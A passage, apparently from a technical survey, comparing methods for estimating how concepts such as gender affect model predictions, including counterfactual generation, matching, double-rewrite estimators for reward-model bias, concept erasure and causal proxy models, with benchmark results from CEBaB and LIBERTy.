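| Generation, ChatGPT with three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Generation, ChatGPT with instructions only | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Matching, encoder trained on the four sets | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Matching, same predicted concept values | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Matching, encoder trained on star ratings | 0.66 | 0.53 |
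| Random review with the new concept value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

The table shows the averages that Gat and colleagues reported over the 24 interventions and five explained models, three small classifiers and two Llama-2 chat models. Generation performed far better than the other methods. The best method in the original CEBaB experiments was the simple one in the fifth row, which predicts a review's concept values and picks any other review with the right combination. It beat most of the more elaborate explanation methods that Abraham and colleagues tested.

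For every method, averaging over ten texts gave better estimates than using one. If the errors of K texts are independent, averaging divides their variance by K, but it does not reduce an error that all the texts share. Random matching, which has the most noise to remove, gained 0.12, while generation gained 0.02 to 0.04. A larger K also brings in worse matches. For one of the classifiers, the trained encoder did best with about 20 matches, and with more than 100 it did worse than with a single match.

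Matching was limited mainly by its pool of about 730 reviews, few of which were close to a counterfactual of any given review. When Gat and colleagues added the human rewrites to the pool, the trained encoder's error fell from 0.52 to 0.09, so the encoder could select a good counterfactual when the pool contained one.

Gat and colleagues repeated the comparison on tweets, with the writer's age, gender and job as the concepts, which is closer to the résumé problem. This time GPT-4 wrote the reference rewrites and ChatGPT wrote the ones used as estimates. Averaged over one and ten texts, the error was 0.39 for generation, 0.59 for the trained encoder and 0.66 for random matching. Generation again had the lowest error, but its cosine distances were between 0.61 and 0.74, compared with 0.16 to 0.35 on the restaurant reviews, so it was much worse at finding the direction of an effect when the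 concept was a trait of the writer. One likely reason is that such traits often have small effects, and noise easily obscures the direction of a small effect.

### A benchmark with a known causal model

Toker and colleagues published LIBERTy in January 2026 to avoid relying on human rewrites. They wrote the process that generates the texts themselves, as a structural causal model, which is a causal graph with an equation for each concept. Each equation computes the value of a concept from the concepts that influence it, plus random noise. In the CV dataset the equation for education is

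education = round(0.4 × (race + age group + gender) + noise)

with the result limited to values from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate). Women are coded as 0 and men as 1, and the noise averages 0.35. A Hispanic woman aged 33 to 44 (race 1, age group 1) with average noise gets 0.4 × 2 + 0.35 = 1.15, which rounds to 1, a bachelor's degree. To make her counterfactual, the program changes gender to 1 and keeps the noise. The sum becomes 1.55, which rounds to 2, a master's degree. It then recomputes everything that depends on education, such as work experience. With average noise throughout, nothing else changes for this applicant.

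GPT-4o turns the values into a personal statement. If it received only the values, its texts would all sound alike, so each prompt also includes a template (a narrative outline taken from a real statement) and a persona with a motive, a skill and a family anecdote. The prompt for the counterfactual reuses both. Toker and colleagues also removed the randomness from GPT-4o's choice of words, because otherwise two texts could differ by chance. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (2025) instead infers the random numbers behind an existing text and reuses them for the counterfactual.

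The other two datasets are interviews with nurses, used to predict workplace violence, and forum posts, used to predict a disease. Each graph has at least eight variables, including the label. Toker and colleagues explained five models. They trained DeBERTa, T5 and Qwen-2.5 on the datasets, and gave Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o instructions instead. To generate counterfactuals, they had Gemini-1.5-Pro edit the original text and told it which concepts to hold fixed and which might change as a consequence. Each matching method chose three texts and averaged over them.

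| Method | Error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, encoder trained to predict the label | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching, similar predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching, same predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching, general sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching, DeBERTa without further training | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Generation | 0.55 | 0.49 |

Generation now ranks below every form of matching, which reverses the earlier order. Its order-faithfulness was 0.49, so it put two concept changes in the right order about as often as chance. The result is more surprising because matching had sparser data to draw on. The eight concepts that shape a CV can combine in 3,456 ways, compared with 81 for CEBaB's four concepts, and Toker and colleagues set aside only 500 texts for the explanation methods.

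### Why did the order reverse?

Toker and colleagues argue that CEBaB favors methods that imitate how its reference texts were written. People wrote those texts by making small edits to a review, and a language model asked for a rewrite does much the same. In LIBERTy, the reference follows from equations that an editor cannot guess. Matched texts come from the same process as the originals, so they reflect it automatically.

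The error measure supports the first part of this argument. The reference effect and the estimate both subtract the model's output on the original review, so that output cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The L2 distance is simply

‖f(human rewrite) − f(machine rewrite)‖

A machine that copied the human edit word for word would get a perfect score of zero, even if the edit was a poor counterfactual. Generation also scored best on the tweets, where GPT-4 had made the references by editing. It seems to do well whenever the references come from editing, whether by a human or a model.

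The second part holds for some concepts. Changing an applicant from a woman to a man adds 0.4 to education before rounding, so education rises by one level in roughly 40% of CVs. Gemini had information that education might change, but not how often. Gemini-1.5-Pro is several generations old, and newer models would probably make cleaner edits, but they could not deduce an equation that exists only in the benchmark.

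If this were the main cause, however, generation should do best on the disease dataset, where a change has few consequences because only two of the seven symptoms influence another symptom. Generation did worst there, with an error of 0.67 and an order-faithfulness of 0.36. A test of prompts on the CVs also counts against the explanation, because adding causal information made little difference. Across three explained models, the error was 0.59 when the prompt named only the concept to change and 0.57 when it also listed the confounders and mediators. Toker and colleagues call the second prompt the best, but in their results a prompt that simply listed all the concepts did slightly better, at 0.54. A more direct test would be to give Gemini the counterfactual value of every concept and see how far the error falls.

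The comparison was also somewhat uneven, because Toker and colleagues averaged three matches but describe no averaging for the rewrites. Judging by the 2023 results, this could explain a few hundredths of the 0.21 gap. For Llama-3.1 on the disease data, generation scored 0.10 on order-faithfulness, far below chance. Ties may be responsible, since two rewrites that leave a model's output unchanged have equal estimated effects and cannot match a reference that ranks one above the other. Without Llama-3.1, generation averages 0.54 and the best matching method averages 0.78, so the reversal remains.

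The success of the best matching method is hard to explain. An encoder trained to predict the label tends to place texts with the same label close together. The explained model is then likely to score the nearest candidate like the original, which would make the estimated effect too small. In a 2023 test on restaurant reviews, an encoder trained on star ratings did no better than random matching when it chose a single text. Toker and colleagues suggest that training on the label creates more meaningful neighbourhoods, but this should have helped with the restaurant reviews as well. They did not test the encoder that Gat and colleagues trained on the four sets, so we don't know whether it would have done even better.

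For a developer auditing a large language model that screens CVs, the reversal is weaker than the averages suggest. With GPT-4o on the CV dataset, generation had the lowest error of all the methods (0.43, against 0.50 for the best matching method), but it also had the lowest order-faithfulness (0.60 against 0.65).

### What synthetic texts and assumed graphs leave uncertain

LIBERTy's equations are not estimates of how the world works. The CV dataset, for instance, codes race from 0 to 3, so average education rises in steps from Black to Hispanic to White to Asian applicants. Toker and colleagues argue that a benchmark for explanations does not need a realistic graph, because an explanation has to be faithful to the model, whatever the model has learned. This is a fair defence of the reference effects, but a less convincing reason to expect the same ranking of methods on real résumés, since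 the ranking reversed between CEBaB and LIBERTy.

The reference texts also differ in more than their concepts. In one published pair, the only intended change is the applicant's socioeconomic status, from low to medium. In the second statement, which GPT-4o wrote from scratch, the applicant has also led teams and fostered "collaborative environments", neither of which appears in the first. LIBERTy's definition includes these additions in the effect because GPT-4o is part of the process that generates the texts, but a developer would call them a mistake. When Toker and colleagues had 13 people check the texts, the readers could find or infer 84.7% of the concept values in the CVs, compared with 97.9% in the interviews and 100% in the forum posts.

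Outside a benchmark, the developer has to assume or learn the causal graph. If the developer wrongly treats work experience as a confounder, the rewrites will hold it fixed, and the measured effect will be closer to the direct effect than to the total effect. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) proposes learning the graph from chains of counterfactual texts. But the method starts from one target language model and how that model interprets the concepts. A developer with fourteen candidate models might therefore end up with fourteen graphs, and would still have to choose one before writing a common set of pairs.

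The two benchmarks also leave the direct effect of gender largely untested. In CEBaB's graph no concept influences another, so the total and direct effects are the same. LIBERTy's references let the mediators change, so they give the total effect. An audit of direct bias requires a rewriter that changes only the name and pronouns, for example from a woman's to a man's. That rewrite would count as wrong under LIBERTy for every CV in which the equations also changed the applicant's education.

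### Does either benchmark test the ranking of models?

Both benchmarks grade an explanation method on one model at a time and then average the grades. Neither tests whether a method correctly ranks the five models by their sensitivity to a given concept, which a developer choosing between the models wants to know. Toker and colleagues do compare their sensitivity to each concept, but they calculate it from the reference texts, not from the explanation methods' estimates.

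Their results do show how evenly the error is spread over the models. Averaged over the three datasets, the errors are:

| Explained model | Matching, encoder trained on the label | Generation |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| T5 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.58 |

The encoder used for matching is a DeBERTa model trained on the same label, and matching is by far the most accurate when the model being explained is also a DeBERTa. Its error for GPT-4o is three times as large. Generation has larger errors, but they vary less between models. Since a ranking depends on the difference between the models' errors, matching could still give the worse ranking despite its lower average error. We cannot tell from these figures whether it does, because they do not show whether a model's errors cancel out over many pairs or mostly go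 in one direction.

They also describe individual effects, which are harder to estimate than the averages a developer would rank. Toker and colleagues ran a second test closer to this use, in which each method ranked the concepts by the size of their average effects on a model. Generation did better on this test, scoring 0.77 on the interviews and 0.60 on the CVs, but only 0.48 on the disease data. The best matching method scored 0.86, 0.78 and 0.88. For GPT-4o on the CVs, however, generation ordered 21 of the 28 pairs of concepts correctly, and the matching method 18.

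The data for a proper test already exist. For each concept, one could rank LIBERTy's five models by the concept's average effect on each model, measured on the reference pairs, then rank them again by each method's estimates of that effect, and count how many of the ten pairs of models both rankings put in the same order.

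## What happens when a rewrite changes more than the concept under test?

A language model that rewrites a woman's résumé as a man's may also correct the spelling or tidy the layout. These extra changes can affect the résumé's score and be mistaken for an effect of gender. They are a particular problem for reward models, which score a language model's answers so that developers can train or evaluate it. *reWordBench* (2025) found that the top reward models on a standard benchmark were all brittle under minor edits that should not have changed their judgments.

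Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) proposed RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), which rewrites each text twice to correct for unintended changes to other attributes. RATE is model-agnostic because it needs only the model's scores.

### Three estimates of one effect

Let R(y) be the score of an answer y. Let W be 1 if the answer has some attribute, such as being long, and 0 if it does not. Re(y, w) is y after a language model has rewritten it so that W = w.

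The naive estimate compares the answers as they stand:

average of R(y) where W = 1, minus average of R(y) where W = 0

The single-rewrite estimate compares each answer with its own rewrite and averages the differences:

R(y) − R(Re(y, 0)) if W = 1
R(Re(y, 1)) − R(y) if W = 0

The double-rewrite estimate replaces the original with a rewrite of the rewrite:

R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) if W = 1
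R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) if W = 0

Reber and colleagues illustrate the difference by testing whether starting a film review with a vowel affects its score, which it should not. One review begins "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scores −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, it also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. A second rewrite restored the opening "It" but not the typos, and the score stayed at −5.6.

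Another review starts with "My girlfriend" and has no typos. GPT-4o changed the opening to "An ex-girlfriend" and then to "My ex-girlfriend", and the three versions scored −5.2, −5.2 and −5.1.

| Estimate | Review with typos (W = 1) | Review without typos (W = 0) | Effect from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | scores −7.6 | scores −5.2 | −2.4 |
| Single rewrite | −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0 | −5.2 − (−5.2) = 0 | −1.0 |
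| Double rewrite | −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0 | −5.2 − (−5.1) = −0.1 | −0.05 |

The double-rewrite estimate compares two texts with correct spelling, so the spelling corrections cancel out. The change from "girlfriend" to "ex-girlfriend" also cancels out because GPT-4o kept it in the second rewrite.

### When do the errors cancel?

Reber and colleagues prove that the double-rewrite estimate is unbiased under two assumptions. They call the features that a rewrite may accidentally change ξ, and the features that it never changes, such as the topic, Z. They assume that the errors do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, so ξ follows the same distribution after every rewrite. They also assume that the errors add to the score without interacting with the attribute:

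R = R₁(W, Z) + R₂(ξ)

The expected difference between the two rewrites is then

[R₁(1, Z) + E R₂(ξ)] − [R₁(0, Z) + E R₂(ξ)] = R₁(1, Z) − R₁(0, Z)

which is the effect of the attribute alone. Reber and colleagues call these "merely sufficient conditions" and say the theorem only shows that the approach can work.

The assumption about direction fails if the rewriter's edits reflect gender stereotypes. For example, the rewriter might change "led a team" to "helped a team" when it rewrites a man as a woman, and change it back when it rewrites her as a man. The two versions would then differ in leadership as well as gender, and a second rewrite cannot remove the difference. The developer would attribute the rewriter's bias to the classifier, and this error could reverse a ranking.

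The same assumption requires the first rewrite to change as much as the second. Suppose the first pass improves the style enough to raise any score by 2.0, and the second adds another 0.5. The double-rewrite estimate is then 0.5 too high for texts that had the attribute, because their twice-rewritten versions have it too, and 0.5 too low for the other texts. With equal numbers of both, the errors cancel in the overall average but remain in the average for each group. Single rewriting produces errors of 2.0 instead of 0.5, but they cancel in the same way. Its overall average is therefore most at risk when one group is larger or, as with the typos, has more for the rewriter to correct.

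The assumption that effects add fails if a classifier favours men by 0.10 among résumés with spelling mistakes and treats men and women equally otherwise. If every rewrite corrects the spelling, the double-rewrite estimate is zero, but the true average effect is 0.05 when half the résumés contain mistakes. A similar problem occurs with probabilities near 0 and 1, since a résumé that already scores 0.97 can gain at most 0.03 from any change. Measuring effects in log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), may reduce this problem.

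### Tests with known answers

Reber and colleagues tested the method on IMDB film reviews. They added typos only to reviews that start with a vowel, and gradually increased the share of misspelled words. The reward model FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 scored the reviews. The naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative as the typos increased, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to the correct answer of zero.

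Their other test replaced the reward model with a DistilBERT classifier that detects whether a review is positive. A review's length should hardly affect its output. Across a series of datasets, each built from about 9,000 reviews, the share of long reviews rose from 50% to 100% among positive reviews and fell from 50% to zero among negative ones. As this correlation between length and positivity grew, the naive estimate of length's effect changed greatly. Both rewriting methods gave estimates near zero, but the single-rewrite estimate became steadily more negative as the correlation grew, while the double-rewrite estimate did not.

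In both tests the right answer is about zero, so a method that always returned zero would have passed. A further test measured how helpfulness affects the scores of the reward model ArmoRM, an effect that should be positive. As Reber and colleagues strengthened the correlation between helpfulness and complexity, the naive estimate rose while the double-rewrite estimate stayed nearly constant. This is good evidence that the double-rewrite estimate is stable, but the test can't show that it is accurate because nobody knows the true effect. The typo test also suits the method unusually well, because GPT-4o corrects nearly all typos whichever direction it rewrites in.

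### How much of the length bias in reward models is real?

When Reber and colleagues compared several leading reward models, the naive estimates of the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness were much larger than the double-rewrite estimates. They suggest that the bias towards long answers, which developers have long suspected in reward models, may be mainly an artifact of naive evaluation.

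Eight randomly chosen answers in the paper's appendix show how a rewrite can change more than length. They come from ELI5, a collection of explanations from an online forum, and were scored by ArmoRM. The estimated effect of length on these eight scores is 0.014 with the naive method, 0.019 with a single rewrite and 0.002 with a double rewrite. Lengthening the four short answers raised their scores by 0.029 on average, but shortening them again lowered the scores by only 0.004. Most of the gain therefore came from something other than length, such as tidier formatting. Eight answers are far too few to measure ArmoRM's bias.

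The comparison also included a model that NCSOFT designed to correct several biases in FsfairX, including length bias. By the double-rewrite estimate, its length bias had fallen less than the naive estimate suggested, and it may have started to penalise complexity. If long answers also tend to be complex, such a penalty would lower the naive estimate of length bias even if the model's reaction to length stayed the same.

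Later work suggests that some length bias is real, though its direction varies. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used double rewriting to test four reward models and three language models that act as judges. The models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time and the version formatted as a list 89.5% of the time. The reward models' preference for lists was close to that of human readers, so it is not necessarily a fault. The plain version was always rewritten twice and the modified version once. If the extra rewrite improves the style, the true preferences for length and lists are somewhat stronger than these figures.

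Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found length-related bias in all five reward models they tested, but in opposite directions. They had a language model expand correct answers to school maths questions from an average of 171 words to 477. An older reward model, based on DeBERTa, scored the expanded answers higher. Several newer ones scored them lower, and became more likely to rank a wrong answer above a correct but wordy one. Only the wordy answers had been rewritten, so some of this drop could come from the rewriting rather than the added length. However, the same language model had written the originals, which limits the difference in style.

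*CoLD* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studied models that score each step of a mathematical solution. Lengthening the steps, either by duplicating text or by having a language model rewrite them more wordily, raised their scores. Duplication avoids the language model's style but adds repetition, so it is most useful as a second check on a result from rewriting.

NCSOFT's possible new penalty on complexity may be part of a wider pattern. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a language model against a reward model with an added length penalty. The language model's answers became shorter, but also more overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. They prove that scores on a fixed set of answers cannot distinguish removing a bias from replacing it with another. This limit also applies to RATE. A developer who uses a reward model for training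 also has to examine the trained model's answers.

### Alternatives to a second rewrite

*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite a manuscript in two opposite rhetorical directions, then compares the two versions. As with the "Male" and "Female" lines added to CVs, changes common to both versions cancel out, including the polishing that comes with any rewrite. Errors that depend on the direction of the rewrite remain.

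In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) object that methods such as RATE can test only attributes chosen in advance and need new rewrites for every example. In their method, a language model proposes a feature that might explain why a reward model scores one answer above another. A rewriter then adds that feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The proposal passes only if the addition raises the score and the removal lowers it. General polishing alone would fail this test because it would raise both scores. With FsfairX as the reward model, 45.6% of GPT-4o's proposals passed the addition test, but only 35.6% passed both.

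In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue that every edit changes both the concept and the wording, so an effect means little without comparing it to the effect of rewording alone. On 919 medical exam questions, swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of a model's answers, and paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%. They recommend comparing each edit with a paraphrase that alters about as many tokens, because larger paraphrases change more answers. When they reanalysed an earlier study of medical triage this way, only 5 of 120 tests were significant, and none of the five involved gender.

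Rerunning the model on the unchanged text is a weaker baseline than running it on paraphrases. In the triage study, 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model had effects larger than the model's random variation, but 12 of those 14 were no longer significant when compared with the effects of paraphrasing.

Unlike double rewriting, the paraphrase test mostly measures whether a model reacts more to a change of gender than to a change of wording, regardless of the direction of the reaction. When Yang and colleagues suspect a particular direction, they use a signed measure. With it, they found that swapping a biography's gender to female lowered the log-odds that a model would choose "professor" over "nurse" by about 0.5, though the swap rarely changed the model's answer. They also warn that paraphrases can alter meaning, which makes the paraphrase test too strict.

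Developers can also avoid rewriting entirely. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, compare existing texts and adjust statistically for everything in them except the concept. The adjustment can only use a numerical summary of each text, so the estimate may be wrong if the summary omits something important. They measure this risk with a robustness value:

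|estimated effect| / (σν)

Here σ² is the error in predicting the outcome from the concept and the summary, and ν² is the average squared weight that the method puts on the texts. The higher the value, the more the summary can omit before the estimated effect might have the wrong sign. A more detailed summary usually lowers σ, but it can also reveal the concept almost perfectly. This is the positivity problem again, and it can be measured because a few texts then receive very large weights, which raises ν.

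### Checking the rewrites

Reber and colleagues suggest comparing the scores of the original texts with those of the twice-rewritten texts. If the rewriter changed only the attribute, the two distributions should match. When they rewrote answers for sentiment and scored them with ArmoRM, the distributions differed, which revealed off-target changes. A developer has to repeat this check for each model. The check also cannot detect a stereotype that the second rewrite reverses, because the final text then matches the original.

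Reading a sample of rewrites catches other failures. GPT-4o sometimes answered a question instead of rewriting it, until Reber and colleagues added an instruction not to. It also did poorly on texts to which the attribute hardly applies. For example, after two rewrites, a neutral question about folding clothes had become one about whether they should be "frustratingly square".

Some checks on rewrites can run automatically. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) lets the rewriter declare an edit infeasible and has another language model judge each rewrite. A program then confirms that the text has changed, that its gender markers fit the edit, and that its word count is between 0.75 and 1.30 times the original's. It also rejects rewrites that contain a profession word or a banned substitute title. An audit of hiring models would need to drop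 the rule about professions, since a résumé has to name the applicant's jobs. It could instead check that job titles, dates and qualifications are the same in both versions.

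## Does fitting the explanation method to one model make it more accurate?

In the tests so far, counterfactual texts have improved the accuracy of explanations far more than fitting the method closely to one model has. A developer can use methods fitted to one classifier to estimate the effect of gender without writing counterfactual résumés. Some of these methods remove information about gender from the classifier's internal vectors and measure how its predictions change. Others train a second model to predict how the classifier would respond to a rewritten résumé. The developer has to set up either kind again for each candidate classifier.

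### Removing a concept from the representation

When Feder and colleagues introduced CausaLM in 2020, they considered it infeasible to generate counterfactual texts automatically. Their method instead changes the representation, meaning the vectors that BERT computes from a text and passes to a classifier. It aims for a representation that stays the same whether the applicant is a man or a woman.

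The developer takes a copy of BERT and trains it further on several tasks at once, minimising

L_language + L_control − λ L_gender

Each L is the error on one task. L_language covers BERT's original training tasks, such as filling in hidden words, so that BERT continues to represent language well. L_gender is the error of a small classifier trained to predict the applicant's gender from BERT's representation. BERT receives the classifier's gradient reversed and multiplied by λ, so it learns to make gender harder to predict. The task is called adversarial because BERT and the classifier are trained toward opposite goals.

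BERT could also hide gender by discarding whatever is correlated with it. If most applicants with engineering degrees are men, BERT might discard the degree subject, and the measured effect of gender would then include the effect of the degree. To guard against this, the control task adds another small classifier that predicts the degree subject, and BERT is trained to keep that classifier's error, L_control, low. The developer chooses the control concepts from a causal graph, as for a rewrite.

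Finally, the developer trains a new classifier on the altered representation and compares it with the original one:

(1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ |pₖ(xᵢ) − p′ₖ(xᵢ)|

Here pₖ and p′ₖ are the probabilities that the original and new classifiers give to class k. If the original gives a résumé 0.60 for "qualified" and 0.40 for "unqualified", and the new one gives it 0.50 for each, the effect for that résumé is 0.20. Because the estimate uses absolute values, the developer cannot tell from it which gender the classifier favours.

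### Tests against known effects

For gender and race, Feder and colleagues built 33,738 sentences from templates, such as "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym", and trained classifiers to predict the mood. They could measure the true effect of gender or race on a prediction by swapping the name and pronouns to create a counterfactual sentence. For adjectives, they deleted every adjective from product and film reviews. For each concept, they trained one classifier on data in which the concept had almost no correlation with the label, one on data with a weak correlation and one on data with a stronger correlation.

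| Concept and its correlation with the label | True effect | CausaLM | INLP | Raw gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, almost none | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.313 | 0.020 |
| Gender, weak | 0.113 | 0.135 | 0.331 | 0.076 |
| Gender, stronger | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.437 | 0.057 |
| Race, almost none | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.591 | 0.080 |
| Race, weak | 0.027 | 0.040 | 0.621 | 0.044 |
| Race, stronger | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.650 | 0.190 |
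| Adjectives, almost none | 0.397 | 0.385 | not tested | 0.010 |
| Adjectives, weak | 0.376 | 0.351 | not tested | 0.094 |
| Adjectives, stronger | 0.634 | 0.603 | not tested | 0.126 |

CausaLM came within 0.04 of the true effect in all nine tests. The raw gap, which is the difference between a classifier's average outputs for texts with and without the concept, understated the effect in seven. Confounding is one reason. Another is that the true effect is an average of the absolute change in output for each text, while the raw gap takes the absolute value after averaging, so opposite changes cancel out. For example, deleting the adjectives can make a positive review look less positive and a negative one less negative. This is probably why the raw gap is only 0.010 for a classifier whose outputs change by 0.397 on average.

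INLP (iterative nullspace projection) repeatedly trains linear classifiers to predict the concept and deletes from the representation the directions they rely on. It overstated the effect in all six tests, and Feder and colleagues suggest this is because it has no control task. However, they chose the names in the first race dataset at random, so race was hardly correlated with anything else in the sentences. Deleting a confounder along with race is therefore unlikely to explain an estimate of 0.591 where the true effect is 0.014. INLP may have damaged the representation more generally. Feder and colleagues also used INLP's own default classifier on its output, which may have added to the difference.

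CausaLM can remove a concept but cannot switch its value, for example from woman to man. A sentence without gender should score between the woman's and the man's version, so removal should have a smaller effect than a switch. Yet CausaLM's estimates were too high in five of the six tests on gender and race. Two separately trained classifiers differ a little even if the concept has no effect, and this may have offset the smaller effect of removal. If so, the estimates are close to the true effects partly because two errors offset each other. Estimates of small effects would then be the least reliable, and the estimate of 0.046 for race is more than three times the true effect.

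CausaLM did less well on the restaurant reviews of CEBaB. Abraham and colleagues compared it with several other methods, none of which could use counterfactual texts, and simple matching on predicted concept values did best overall. INLP estimated the direction of effects as well as matching did, but CausaLM did not. The comparison was uneven, because CausaLM and INLP can estimate only the effect of removing a concept, and only two of the six possible changes to each concept remove it. Both methods give the same estimate whether a review's service changes from negative to positive or from negative to unknown. Abraham and colleagues suggest that INLP did better than CausaLM because it works on the original model, while CausaLM trains a new one.

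### Training a proxy on counterfactual texts

A causal proxy model does learn from counterfactual texts. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* describes two versions, each of which starts as a copy of the explained model and trains on pairs of reviews, x and x̃, that differ in one concept. The simpler version adds a marker to the original review, for example one that stands for "service becomes positive". The proxy P then learns two things about the explained model f:

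P(x) ≈ f(x)
P(x + marker) ≈ f(x̃)

The second objective has three times the weight of the first. After training, the developer can estimate the effect as P(x + marker) − f(x), without a rewrite of the review being explained.

The hidden-state version replaces a fixed slice of the proxy's internal vector (192 numbers for BERT) with the slice that the proxy computes for another review with positive service. With no marker, the proxy receives information about the change only through this slice, so training pushes it to store information about service there.

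The proxies learned from 19,684 pairs based on CEBaB's human rewrites, while GPT-3 generated counterfactuals from a prompt containing six such pairs. The table shows errors averaged over the same three measures as before. The third column is for a hidden-state proxy that imitates the explained model on original reviews but has no counterfactual objective.

| Explained model | Matching, one text | Proxy without counterfactual objective | Hidden-state proxy | Generation, GPT-3 |
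|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| GPT-2 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| LSTM | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.41 |

This comparison is close to like for like because the explained models and test reviews are the same, and the last two columns draw on the same human rewrites. A proxy that only imitated the explained model was no better overall than picking one similar review. Adding the counterfactual objective cut the proxy's error by about a third, and GPT-3, which had no information about the explained models, did as well or better. The version with markers was slightly more accurate than the hidden-state version and, usually, than GPT-3.

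Counterfactual texts do not help every method. The S-Learner, a regression that predicts the explained model's output from a review's concept values, hardly improved when it received the same rewrites. It learned from the rewrites as additional reviews, without pairing each one with its original.

Proxies had a clearer advantage when no human rewrites were available and the training pairs were different diners' reviews that matched on all concepts but one. The cosine distance was 0.45 to 0.50 for hidden-state proxies and 0.51 to 0.57 for GPT-3. GPT-3's prompt now contained pairs of unrelated reviews, which were probably not very useful as examples of editing. For BERT, the overall error was 0.49 with the proxy that used markers and 0.62 with a single match. Part of this gain may come from averaging, since the proxy learns from many matches. Gat and colleagues got a similar improvement by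 averaging ten matches without any training, although they were explaining different models.

All these tests use CEBaB, whose reference texts are human edits. A proxy trained on human edits learns to predict how the explained model responds to such edits, including any off-target changes the editors tend to make. Nobody has yet reported how proxies perform on LIBERTy, where generation no longer outperformed matching. LIBERTy has no counterfactual texts for training explanation methods, so a proxy would have to learn from matched pairs.

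### Can the proxy replace the original model?

The proxies predicted star ratings about as well as the models they imitated. On macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives every star rating equal weight, the hidden-state proxies scored between 0.59 and 0.71 and the originals between 0.60 and 0.70. The proxies also explained their own behaviour more accurately than that of the originals, with error falling from 0.38 to 0.30 for RoBERTa and from 0.45 to 0.37 for the LSTM. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* concludes that a developer could replace the original with the proxy and have one model that both predicts and explains.

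This is useful to a developer who has already chosen a model. It is less useful for choosing one, because the proxy is a new model with its own biases. The developer would need to test it on résumé pairs before deploying it.

### Linear erasure and concept attributions on LIBERTy

LEACE, a more recent erasure method than INLP, calculates in a single step the smallest change to a model's internal vectors that removes all linearly encoded information about a concept. The concept's estimated effect is the difference between the model's predictions before and after the erasure.

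Toker and colleagues applied LEACE only to the disease dataset, where erasing a concept has a clear meaning: the patient does not have the symptom. There is no equivalent for an applicant's gender. LEACE had an error of 0.65 and an order-faithfulness of 0.46, while the best matching method had 0.36 and 0.75. The averages for LEACE cover three explained models, however, and those for matching cover five, because LEACE needs access to a model's internals. On the three models that all the methods explained, the results are:

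| Explained model | LEACE | Generation | Matching, encoder trained on the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, error | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| T5, error | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| Qwen-2.5, error | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| Average error | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Average order-faithfulness | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.79 |

Matching outperforms LEACE by a wider margin when both are compared on the same models. LEACE and generation are about equally poor at ordering effects, but LEACE has a lower error than generation for two of the three models.

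This is weak evidence against erasure in general. Toker and colleagues calculated the erasure from the vectors in each model's final layer but applied it at the embedding layer, where the text first enters the network. The same direction may not represent the same symptom in both layers. Erasure also cannot estimate the effect of adding a symptom, so it would inevitably do badly on any test pairs that added one.

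ConceptShap gives each concept a Shapley value, as SHAP does for words, and ranks concepts for a model as a whole. It needs a direction for each concept inside the model. Toker and colleagues obtained these with TCAV, which trains a linear classifier to separate the internal vectors of texts with and without the concept. ConceptShap's ranking agreed with the true one on 44% of concept pairs for workplace violence, 33% for disease and 45% for CVs, while guessing would give about 50%. On the same three models, matching scored between 84% and 92%. ConceptShap did poorly partly because it credits a concept for improving the model's predictive performance, and a classifier can react strongly to a concept such as gender without becoming more accurate.

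### Why separate fits make rankings harder to trust

A ranking of models can be wrong if the explanation error is larger for some models than for others. Shared rewrites at least give every model the same texts, while fitting a method separately to each model adds differences in training runs and settings, and some fits may turn out poorly. LEACE's error ranged from 0.46 to 0.87 across the three models, and generation's from 0.54 to 0.63. These figures are for individual texts and may partly average out, but they give the developer little reason to assume that LEACE is equally accurate for every model.

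The hidden-state proxy has a similar problem. It worked best with a slice from layer 10 of BERT, layer 8 of RoBERTa and layer 12 of GPT-2, and *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* selected these layers by their scores on CEBaB. A developer without reference effects could not select layers this way and might explain one candidate model with a good slice and another with a poor one. For GPT-2, the proxy's errors also varied more by chance, with standard deviations of 0.04 to 0.05 across three runs, compared with at most 0.01 for GPT-3's rewrites.

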